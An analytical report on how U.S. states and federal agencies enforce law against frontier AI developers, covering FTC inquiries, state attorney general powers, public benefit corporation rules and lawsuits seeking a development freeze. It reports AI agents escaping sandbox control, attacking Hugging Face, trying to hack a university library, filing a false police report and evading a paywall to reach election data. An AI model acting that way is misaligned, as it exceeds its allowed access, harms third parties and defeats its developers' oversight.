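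One of the five cases was against Rytr, a company whose software could write customer reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its old orders and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC canceled the Rytr order.

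The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr. The complaint's reasoning would have let the FTC sue the maker of any writing tool, even a pencil, because someone could use it to write a fake review. This criticism is reasonable, but it will make the FTC slower to act against a developer whose model criminals might misuse. The FTC could still sue a company that knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use its product to break the law.

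The FTC has continued to bring cases against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 such cases from 2024 to May 2026. At least three began after January 2025. In one, three marketing companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over a tool that supposedly listened to people's conversations to target advertisements, when the companies were reselling email lists.

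DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a "dual approach", with less enforcement over what AI products can do and continued enforcement over false claims. None of the cases he describes is against a frontier AI company. The FTC's larger inquiries matter more here:

| FTC action | Begun | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand to OpenAI about ChatGPT | July 2023 | No case announced |
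| Study of AI partnerships at five companies | January 2024 | Staff report published in January 2025 |
| Operation AI Comply, five cases | September 2024 | Rytr order canceled; FBA Machine agreed to a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its AI products | Late 2024 | Expanded in early 2026 |
| Study of companion chatbots at seven companies | September 2025 | No findings apparently published |
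| Investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Summer 2026 | Demands for documents and testimony |

All three FTC commissioners were Republicans when the agency approved the chatbot study, but the study's focus on children gave it bipartisan appeal. The study asked the companies how they reduce harm to children and what they do with users' conversations. It had no specific law-enforcement purpose and cannot itself end in a penalty, though the answers could lead to a lawsuit.

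The 2026 investigation is more serious. The FTC confirmed it on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

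On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its stock-market listing to investors. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus appeared to confirm that warning. But the evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic is weak, because OpenAI received a similar demand for documents and people at other AI companies also had to testify.

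### The retreat in consumer finance and discrimination

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) retreated much further. The administration told the bureau's staff to stop work in February 2025 and sent more than 1,400 layoff notices that April, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026). Litigation over the layoffs was still under way in July 2026.

*Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (Claypool, 2026) counts the federal investigations, lawsuits and other actions that the administration inherited and then canceled or froze in its first year. Claypool works for Public Citizen, which has criticized OpenAI's restructuring.

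| Agency | Canceled or frozen actions |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | 53 |
| CFPB | 45 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 30 |
| FTC | 11 |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 10 |
| All federal agencies | 159 |

These numbers cover every industry, and very few of the actions were about AI. They also leave out new cases the administration opened and are not compared with the cases dropped under earlier presidents. Claypool cautions that the data are incomplete and that an investigation does not prove a company broke the law.

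One of the investigations the CFPB closed was into whether Meta misused people's financial data for advertising. But the CFPB mainly oversees financial companies, so its retreat matters more for a bank that uses AI to refuse loans than for the developer that trained the model.

The retreat on discrimination could affect AI more directly. Trump ordered agencies not to rely on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal because it hurts one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. The employment commission then dropped a case against Amazon over its treatment of pregnant workers. People who think hiring software is biased often need this theory, because it is hard to prove that a program was meant to discriminate.

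### What states can take over

New York's case against Capital One is a good example of a state stepping in for a federal enforcer. The CFPB sued the bank over savings accounts that paid old customers less than new ones, then dropped the case in February 2025. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, filed her own lawsuit that May. When customers reached a proposed settlement in a separate class action, she led a bipartisan group of 18 attorneys general in telling the judge that it paid too little. In April 2026 the judge approved a revised deal worth $425 million, and James said she would drop her case.

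She helped improve the settlement, but private lawyers had brought the case that produced the money. Without them, New York might have recovered less, and only for its own residents.

States may also be able to get money from companies more easily than the FTC can. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. DLA Piper explains that if the marketing companies had not settled, the FTC would have had to win an order against them and then file a second case in federal court to seek money. California, by contrast, can ask for penalties in its first lawsuit.

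Some federal statutes let state attorneys general sue to enforce them. NAAG's *State Attorney General Enforcement of Federal Statutes* (2024) lists antitrust and consumer-finance law among these. States can also enforce the federal children's privacy law, which is more useful against chatbot companies. The law review article *State Enforcement of Federal Law* argues that this power lets states decide how aggressively to enforce a federal statute and press their own reading of it, even where Congress has displaced state law.

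The federal government can shrink states' power to enforce federal consumer-finance law. States can generally enforce only the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulations against a national bank, not the underlying statute, so the bureau can remove the basis for a state's case by repealing a rule. The administration has also tried to limit states' authority to enforce the statute, according to News From The States.

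States can also replace some nationwide federal orders, if a company settles with a few of them and changes its product everywhere.

### What stays in Washington

The Commerce Department, not a state attorney general, decides under federal export law which countries may buy advanced chips or receive a model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. If a developer planned to sell a hacking model to a foreign military, the company's home state might sue it for lying about the sale, but only the federal government could refuse an export license.

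States also lack routine access to classified information. Most attorneys general need some suspicion of a violation before they can demand documents, so they could not easily order seven companies to answer questions for a general study, as the FTC did.

Foreign relations also limit what states can do. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and courts sometimes strike down state laws that interfere with the president's diplomacy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. Bonta can use an attack on a foreign government's database as evidence that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, but he cannot negotiate an agreement between the two countries on how to handle future attacks.

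A federal agency that steps back can also prevent states from acting. In May 2025 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission dropped its attempt to stop Kalshi, an online prediction market, from taking bets on elections. In April 2026 it joined the Justice Department in suing Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois for trying to apply their gambling laws to such markets. Days later a federal appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that federal law displaced New Jersey's gambling laws for sports contracts on markets like Kalshi.

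The commission could make this argument because Congress had given it exclusive authority over certain trades. No federal agency has similar authority over AI models, and Trump's December 2025 executive order could not create it.

### Do states do more when federal agencies do less?

The best count of state activity comes from the law firm Troutman, whose *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) tracks 307 state actions on privacy, cybersecurity and AI since 2020, including lawsuits, settlements, investigations and official guidance.

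| Period | All actions | AI actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | not given |
| 2024 | 65 | 9 |
| 2025 | 99 | 14 |
| January–April 2026 | 43 | 12 |

State enforcement grew after Trump returned to office, but it was already growing fast. The total rose by an average of about 45% a year from 2022 to 2024, then by 52% in 2025. If 2026 continues at its early pace, growth will be about 30%. If states were making up for much of the lost federal enforcement, the 2025 increase should have been larger, though growth might have slowed without the federal retreat.

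Seven of the 12 state AI actions in early 2026 were guidance or statements of priorities, which do not replace federal lawsuits, so the total overstates how far states have filled the gap. Troutman also has a reason to emphasize the increase, because it sells legal defense to companies that worry about such actions.

States do not always make up for weaker federal enforcement, as environmental law shows. Federal civil settlements with polluters fell from 186 in 2013 to 112 in 2021 and 40 in 2025, according to *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term*, a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group. The group's *State of Decline* (2025) found that 27 states had cut their own environmental agencies' budgets. Texas cut its agency's funding by a third between 2010 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation.

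An earlier report by the group, *The Thin Green Line* (2019), found that states had eliminated more than 4,400 pollution-control jobs over a decade. California added jobs during that period, and without it the loss was 5,705, about 14% of the workforce.

Most of these cuts came before 2025, so they do not show how states responded to the latest federal decline. Budgets and jobs are also imperfect measures of enforcement, and fewer cases do not necessarily mean more harm. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) notes that air pollution fell even as federal inspections dropped from 11,000 in 2013 to 8,500 in 2024, and that what matters is whether companies comply.

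In consumer finance, nobody appears to have checked how many of the CFPB's 45 canceled or frozen actions the states picked up. The Capital One case shows that states can take over a dropped action, but even with a few such successes, there could still be many cases that nobody took over.

For frontier AI, state and federal enforcement increased in the same year. The 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. The FTC began its investigation that summer and sent its demands in October, on the same day that eight states sued. Public alarm about AI, especially after the Hugging Face attack, explains this better than a gap in federal enforcement does.

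### Which states act, and against whom

The ten most active states led 161 of the 307 actions in Troutman's data, just over half. California led 32, New York 26, North Carolina 24 and Texas 19. The ten include some states run by each party and a few small states, such as Hawaii, so size and politics do not fully explain which states are most active.

Gibson Dunn describes Democratic attorneys general as a check on federal policy and Republican ones as partners in carrying it out. For example, Bonta, a Democrat, called his investigation of companies that use personal data to set prices a response to the administration's "abandonment of critical consumer protection work". Gibson Dunn lists children's online safety and AI among the issues that unite attorneys general of both parties.

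But Republican attorneys general do not follow Trump's lead on AI. Most of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 were Republicans, as were all 15 who had written to the company about the Hugging Face attack (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). State oversight of AI therefore depends less on which party controls Washington.

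An attorney general's party still affects which harms get attention. The attorneys general of Texas and Florida have issued opinions calling many diversity programs illegal, so they seem unlikely to take over federal cases about unintended discrimination by hiring software. A state office in California is more likely to bring such a case.

Republican attorneys general may be more interested in political bias. In May 2026 Texas sued a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, alleging that it presented its advice as objective while putting environmental and social goals ahead of investors' returns. Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia filed similar lawsuits the same day. The FTC's July 2026 draft policy would treat an AI company as deceptive if it secretly designed its model to favor other goals over accuracy. An attorney general could try the same argument under state law.

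Residents of states that don't sue still benefit when a company changes a model for everyone, but the money goes only to the states that sued. Google's 2025 privacy settlement with Texas awarded the state $1.375 billion, or about $44 per resident, while neighboring Louisiana received none of it.

Product changes that a company can switch on by location may not spread to other states either. Alabama's $12.2 million settlement with a gaming platform requires age checks and stronger parental controls. The platform could offer them everywhere, but Alabama cannot require it to. When a state's attorney general is inactive, problems that mainly affect its residents are also less likely to be investigated, such as a chatbot that gives false information about that state's benefits.

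### The case for working together

Federal and state enforcers can do more together than either can alone. In 2019 the FTC and New York accused Google's YouTube of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. Google paid $170 million, of which New York received $34 million, and agreed to require channel owners to identify videos made for children. The federal order protected children in every state, including those whose attorneys general had taken no action.

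A joint case can also continue after one of the enforcers drops out. The Justice Department and 30 attorneys general sued the concert company Live Nation in 2024, alleging an illegal monopoly. The department later settled, but some of the states refused to. On 15 April 2026 a jury found that Live Nation had maintained an unlawful monopoly, as MoFo reported. The states could use the case they had built with federal lawyers without having to accept the federal settlement.

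The same approach could help with OpenAI. The FTC is asking for documents on security incidents, and Bonta says he could not get full details of OpenAI's incidents. Federal law lets the FTC share documents it obtains by subpoena with state law enforcers who promise to keep them confidential. Sharing them could save dozens of offices from arguing with OpenAI over the same questions. However, the FTC does not have to share them, and it is unclear whether Bonta has asked it to.

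Coordination would also reduce the risk of conflicting orders. OpenAI could not obey both a federal order to keep detailed records of its users' conversations and a state order to delete them. But a state that relies too much on a federal partner may be left with nothing if the partner drops the case. An attorney general who keeps a separate investigation open has some protection against that.

### What the 2026 elections could change

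Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump will choose the heads of federal agencies until January 2029. Congress can fund an agency's investigations of AI companies, but it cannot make the agency sue them. The FTC is therefore unlikely to revive the theory it used against Rytr just because Congress changed hands.

Congressional committees can help the states more quickly. They can subpoena AI companies and question executives in public, and an attorney general could use the executives' testimony as evidence. Congress could also let attorneys general enforce federal AI rules, as the FRONTIER Act would, although Trump could veto the bill.

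Thousands of lawyers have left federal agencies since January 2025, and many went to work for Democratic attorneys general, according to a New York Times report cited by Gibson Dunn. Rohit Chopra, a former CFPB director, now heads California's new consumer-protection agency. If federal agencies started bringing more cases again after 2029, some of these people would probably return to Washington, which might weaken the states.

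A more active FTC might also settle with OpenAI before the states get to trial. The states would not be parties to the settlement, so it would not normally stop them from pursuing their own claims. But OpenAI could tell a state judge that a federal order already required it to secure its tests, and the judge might see less need for another order.

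## Do the powers extend to AI companies without a controlling charity?

OpenAI is the only leading frontier AI company that a charity controls, so attorneys general cannot simply negotiate with Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI arm as they did with OpenAI in 2025. Consumer-protection and nuisance law apply to all of these companies. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has also been able to seek penalties from large developers that do not follow their own published safety plans. But none of these laws gives a state a say in who controls a company, which was a large part of what California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI.

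### Why OpenAI's position in 2025 was unusual

Bonta and Jennings had charitable assets to protect, and OpenAI faced a funding deadline and needed them not to oppose its restructuring. Anthropic was also in a hurry when it listed its shares in November 2026, but it had no charitable assets for a state to protect. No attorney general appears to have set conditions on the listing.

OpenAI may need the two offices' consent again. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was making it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. If it did, Bonta and Jennings could ask for new safety terms in return.

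For companies without a controlling charity, the nearest equivalent is a merger. An attorney general can sue to block one under antitrust law, so a developer that wants to buy a competitor has a reason to negotiate. But the state's objection would have to be about competition, so a condition about testing models for dangerous abilities would be hard to justify.

### Which powers apply to which company

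| Company | Legal form | Charity supervision | Most useful state powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | Yes, through the foundation | All of those below, plus the 2025 conditions |
| Anthropic | PBC; a trust elects most directors | Probably not | Deception claims, SB 53, investor protection |
| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary company | No | Antitrust, privacy, SB 53 |
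| Meta | Ordinary company | No | Child safety, privacy, SB 53 |
| SpaceX's AI arm | Part of an ordinary company | No | Laws on sexual images, consumer protection, SB 53 |

States can win a large settlement from a company that no charity controls. Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety is far more than OpenAI has paid any state, but the states had to sue to get it.

State actions against Google have mostly concerned privacy and competition. In April 2025, 17 attorneys general and the Justice Department won an antitrust case against it, according to Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. In a separate case that states also joined, over Google's search monopoly, a federal judge barred the company from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot. Antitrust law can therefore affect how a company distributes an AI model, but the judge was protecting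 Google's competitors rather than public safety.

Antitrust law could make safety agreements harder. A private lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). An attorney general who persuaded several developers to pause together might give other plaintiffs evidence for a similar case.

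SpaceX's AI arm has been the most willing to sue. As xAI, it sued Bonta in late 2025 over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries instead of suing. He thinks xAI's arguments that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets could come up again in challenges to other AI transparency laws. The company also sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026, and Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes both lawsuits.

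Bonta's theory about OpenAI's escaped agents could apply to other developers too. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) says his office is monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with state law, but so far he has sued only OpenAI over an escape.

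### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. In practice, Delaware leaves enforcement of such a company's mission almost entirely to shareholders, so the state's attorney general has little role in enforcing it.

The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. In its charter, Anthropic promises to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to documents quoted by Willison (2026).

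Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue over that balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. The limit covers every type of lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty, and the section makes no exception for the attorney general or for people the company harms.

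Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for investors to sue. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and two percent of that would be $35 billion. But once the shares were listed, an investor needed only $2 million in shares, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83.

Winning would still be hard. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's board read a report that a new model had a small chance of helping terrorists, discussed it for a day, and released the model because a competitor was about to release something worse. A judge would probably find that some sensible people would have approved the release, even if a shareholder thought it was reckless.

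A state could meet the ownership rule through its pension fund. A large fund could easily own $2 million of Anthropic stock, and in some states the attorney general represents the fund in court. But the fund would be suing as an investor, and because its trustees have to look after retirees' money, they may not want to sue over a decision that raised the share price.

Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that abuses its corporate powers. This remedy is so drastic that it would be almost useless in a dispute about one model.

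The same rules apply to OpenAI Group PBC, but the OpenAI Foundation owns far more than 2% of it, so the foundation could sue the company's directors for neglecting the public benefit. The attorneys general can press the foundation to use its rights. Anthropic has no large shareholder that the attorneys general supervise in this way.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is supposed to protect its mission. The trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The arrangement looks a little like the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's board, but no state negotiated it, and Anthropic does not have to tell a state before changing it.

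Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. After a close reading of Anthropic's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warns investors its structure may make directors hard to replace.

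An attorney general could try to supervise the trust as a charity, but Anthropic probably has the better argument against it. No court appears to have considered the question. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called it a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. A state could argue that working for the benefit of humanity is a charitable purpose, whatever Anthropic calls the trust. Anthropic would reply that the trust exists to help govern a business that makes money for investors, and that it holds voting rights rather than donated property.

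Even PBC status is voluntary. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to drop it with board approval and an ordinary majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. CNBC reported that xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it.

Anthropic's listing made New York's Martin Act more important. The act lets the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sue over misleading statements to investors without proving intent to deceive. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard worked when its own tests showed that it didn't, she could sue even if no customer had read the claim. But investors may not care much about the details of a safety test. New York lost a Martin Act case against ExxonMobil in 2019, when a judge found that the company's statements about the costs of climate rules would not have misled a reasonable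 investor.

### Companies that promise less

A deception claim requires a misleading statement, so Anthropic is more likely to face such a claim than a competitor that says little about safety, even if Anthropic is more careful.

A company can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by promising less. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. An attorney general could still sue if Anthropic had broken the pledge while claiming publicly to keep it, but could not make the company keep the pledge forever. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic played down in its filing how much it would sacrifice for safety, and that it would not slow development unless the whole industry did.

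Law360 reports that the filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Like OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks, these disclosures would weaken a deception claim but could help a state prove in a nuisance case that the company knew of the risks.

Companies still make new promises when they want to avoid regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks as they train and deploy models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction. However, if a company advertised that it followed the accord but skipped the checks, an attorney general could try to prove that the advertising was deceptive.

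If a company makes no such claims, a state can still argue that the company's conduct was unfair. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy already found in a specific law. Under either test, a judge would have more room to decide that AI safety is a matter for legislators.

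### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm in the same San Francisco court. They were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general whose office helped lead the December 2025 letter to AI companies about sycophantic chatbots.

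The nonprofits want two court orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best system on the day the suit was filed. The other would stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

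The complaint also describes real incidents, and not all of them involve OpenAI. It says AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police, and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. News reports cited in the complaint attribute the last two incidents to Anthropic's models.

According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits name five practices that they consider unlawful:

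1. building AI systems that improve themselves;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, citing past incidents and possible future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

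The fourth practice is the easiest to challenge in court, because hacking is illegal and has already happened. The second is the hardest, because no law bans developing artificial general intelligence. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a business can be liable for unfair competition even if no other law prohibits what it did, but not if the legislature has clearly permitted it. The companies might argue that SB 53 permits frontier development by regulating it. That argument seems weak, since SB 53 sets conditions on developers but does not establish that development is safe or lawful in every case.

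The freeze would treat the five companies unequally. Each company would have to stop at its own level, so whichever was ahead on 12 November would stay ahead, and a developer outside the lawsuit could overtake them all. The judge would also need a way to measure capability. It is unclear whether the order would allow a new model that was better at medicine but worse at programming.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October asked for an order narrower than a complete freeze. Claims Journal reports that they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge might find this more reasonable, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is aligned.

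Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' lawsuit. No judge appears to have ruled on any part of it by early December.

### What private plaintiffs must show

The nonprofits and Bonta are using the same statute, but in 2004 California voters passed Proposition 64, which made the statute much harder for private plaintiffs to use.

| | Nonprofit or other private plaintiff | California's attorney general |
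|---|---|---|
| Loss | Must have lost money or property because of the practice | Does not have to show a loss |
| Public nuisance, as a separate claim | Needs a special injury of its own | Can sue for the public |
| Evidence before suing | Mostly public information | Can subpoena the company |
| Possible awards | An injunction and the return of lost money or property | Also penalties of up to $2,500 per violation |
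| SB 53 penalties | Cannot seek them | Can seek them |

The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms that the companies' models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This basis for suing has good support in California law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's highest court let a doctors' group sue an insurer because its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy, and had done so to protect the group's mission rather than to prepare for the lawsuit.

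The AI companies will probably ask how these nonprofits differ. An organization that exists to campaign on AI would have spent its money on AI anyway, so it may struggle to show that any particular company caused the expense. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it shifted resources from other work, which should help its case. The nonprofits would also have to connect their spending to each of the five companies. An attorney general would not face these problems.

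Private plaintiffs can sue when an attorney general is unwilling to, and they do not have to worry about a company moving jobs out of the state. If the judge decides they have no right to sue, Bonta could still bring similar claims against the other four developers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to make certain minimum promises. New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

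| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Similar |
| Safety plan | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
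| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Lawsuits by early December 2026 | None known | Not yet in force |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law also requires large developers to publish transparency reports about their frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025) and protects AI workers who report dangers (DLA Piper, *The State AG Dispatch*, 2025). All five developers that the nonprofits sued are almost certainly large enough to be covered.

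For an attorney general, the most useful part of SB 53 is the requirement that developers follow their own plans. Suppose a developer's plan says outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company skips the test. In a deception case, Bonta would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead the public. Under SB 53, he would only have to show that the company made the promise in its plan and did not keep it.

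But the company writes the plan and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A single $1 million penalty would be trivial for a company worth $1.75 trillion, so the law would have little effect without repeated violations or bad publicity.

An early dispute shows why the wording of a company's safety framework matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it required the safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Bonta does not appear to have brought a case over it. If a company can break its framework and then successfully argue that the framework meant something else,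 an attorney general will need to insist on clearer frameworks.

### Why California's lawsuit does not cite SB 53

The California Attorney General does not appear to have explained why the title page of his complaint leaves out SB 53, and lawyers do not seem to have commented publicly on his reasons.

The best available explanation is Politico's report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. According to Constantin, OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The request suggests that OpenAI did not think SB 53 clearly covered the experimental models in its sandbox.

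That explains why Bonta could not easily sue over a failure to report the attack, but it does not fully explain why he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan. SB 53 requires the plan to cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the monitoring its framework called for. He may have doubted that testing an unfinished model counts as internal use, or that the attack involved a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

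Bonta may also have preferred the older laws because he wants an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance, which they let a judge grant, while SB 53 provides for penalties. But if SB 53 does apply, leaving it out reduces the penalties he can seek. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $80 million under SB 53, compared with $200,000 for one defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. He could still ask to add an SB 53 claim if OpenAI's internal records support one.
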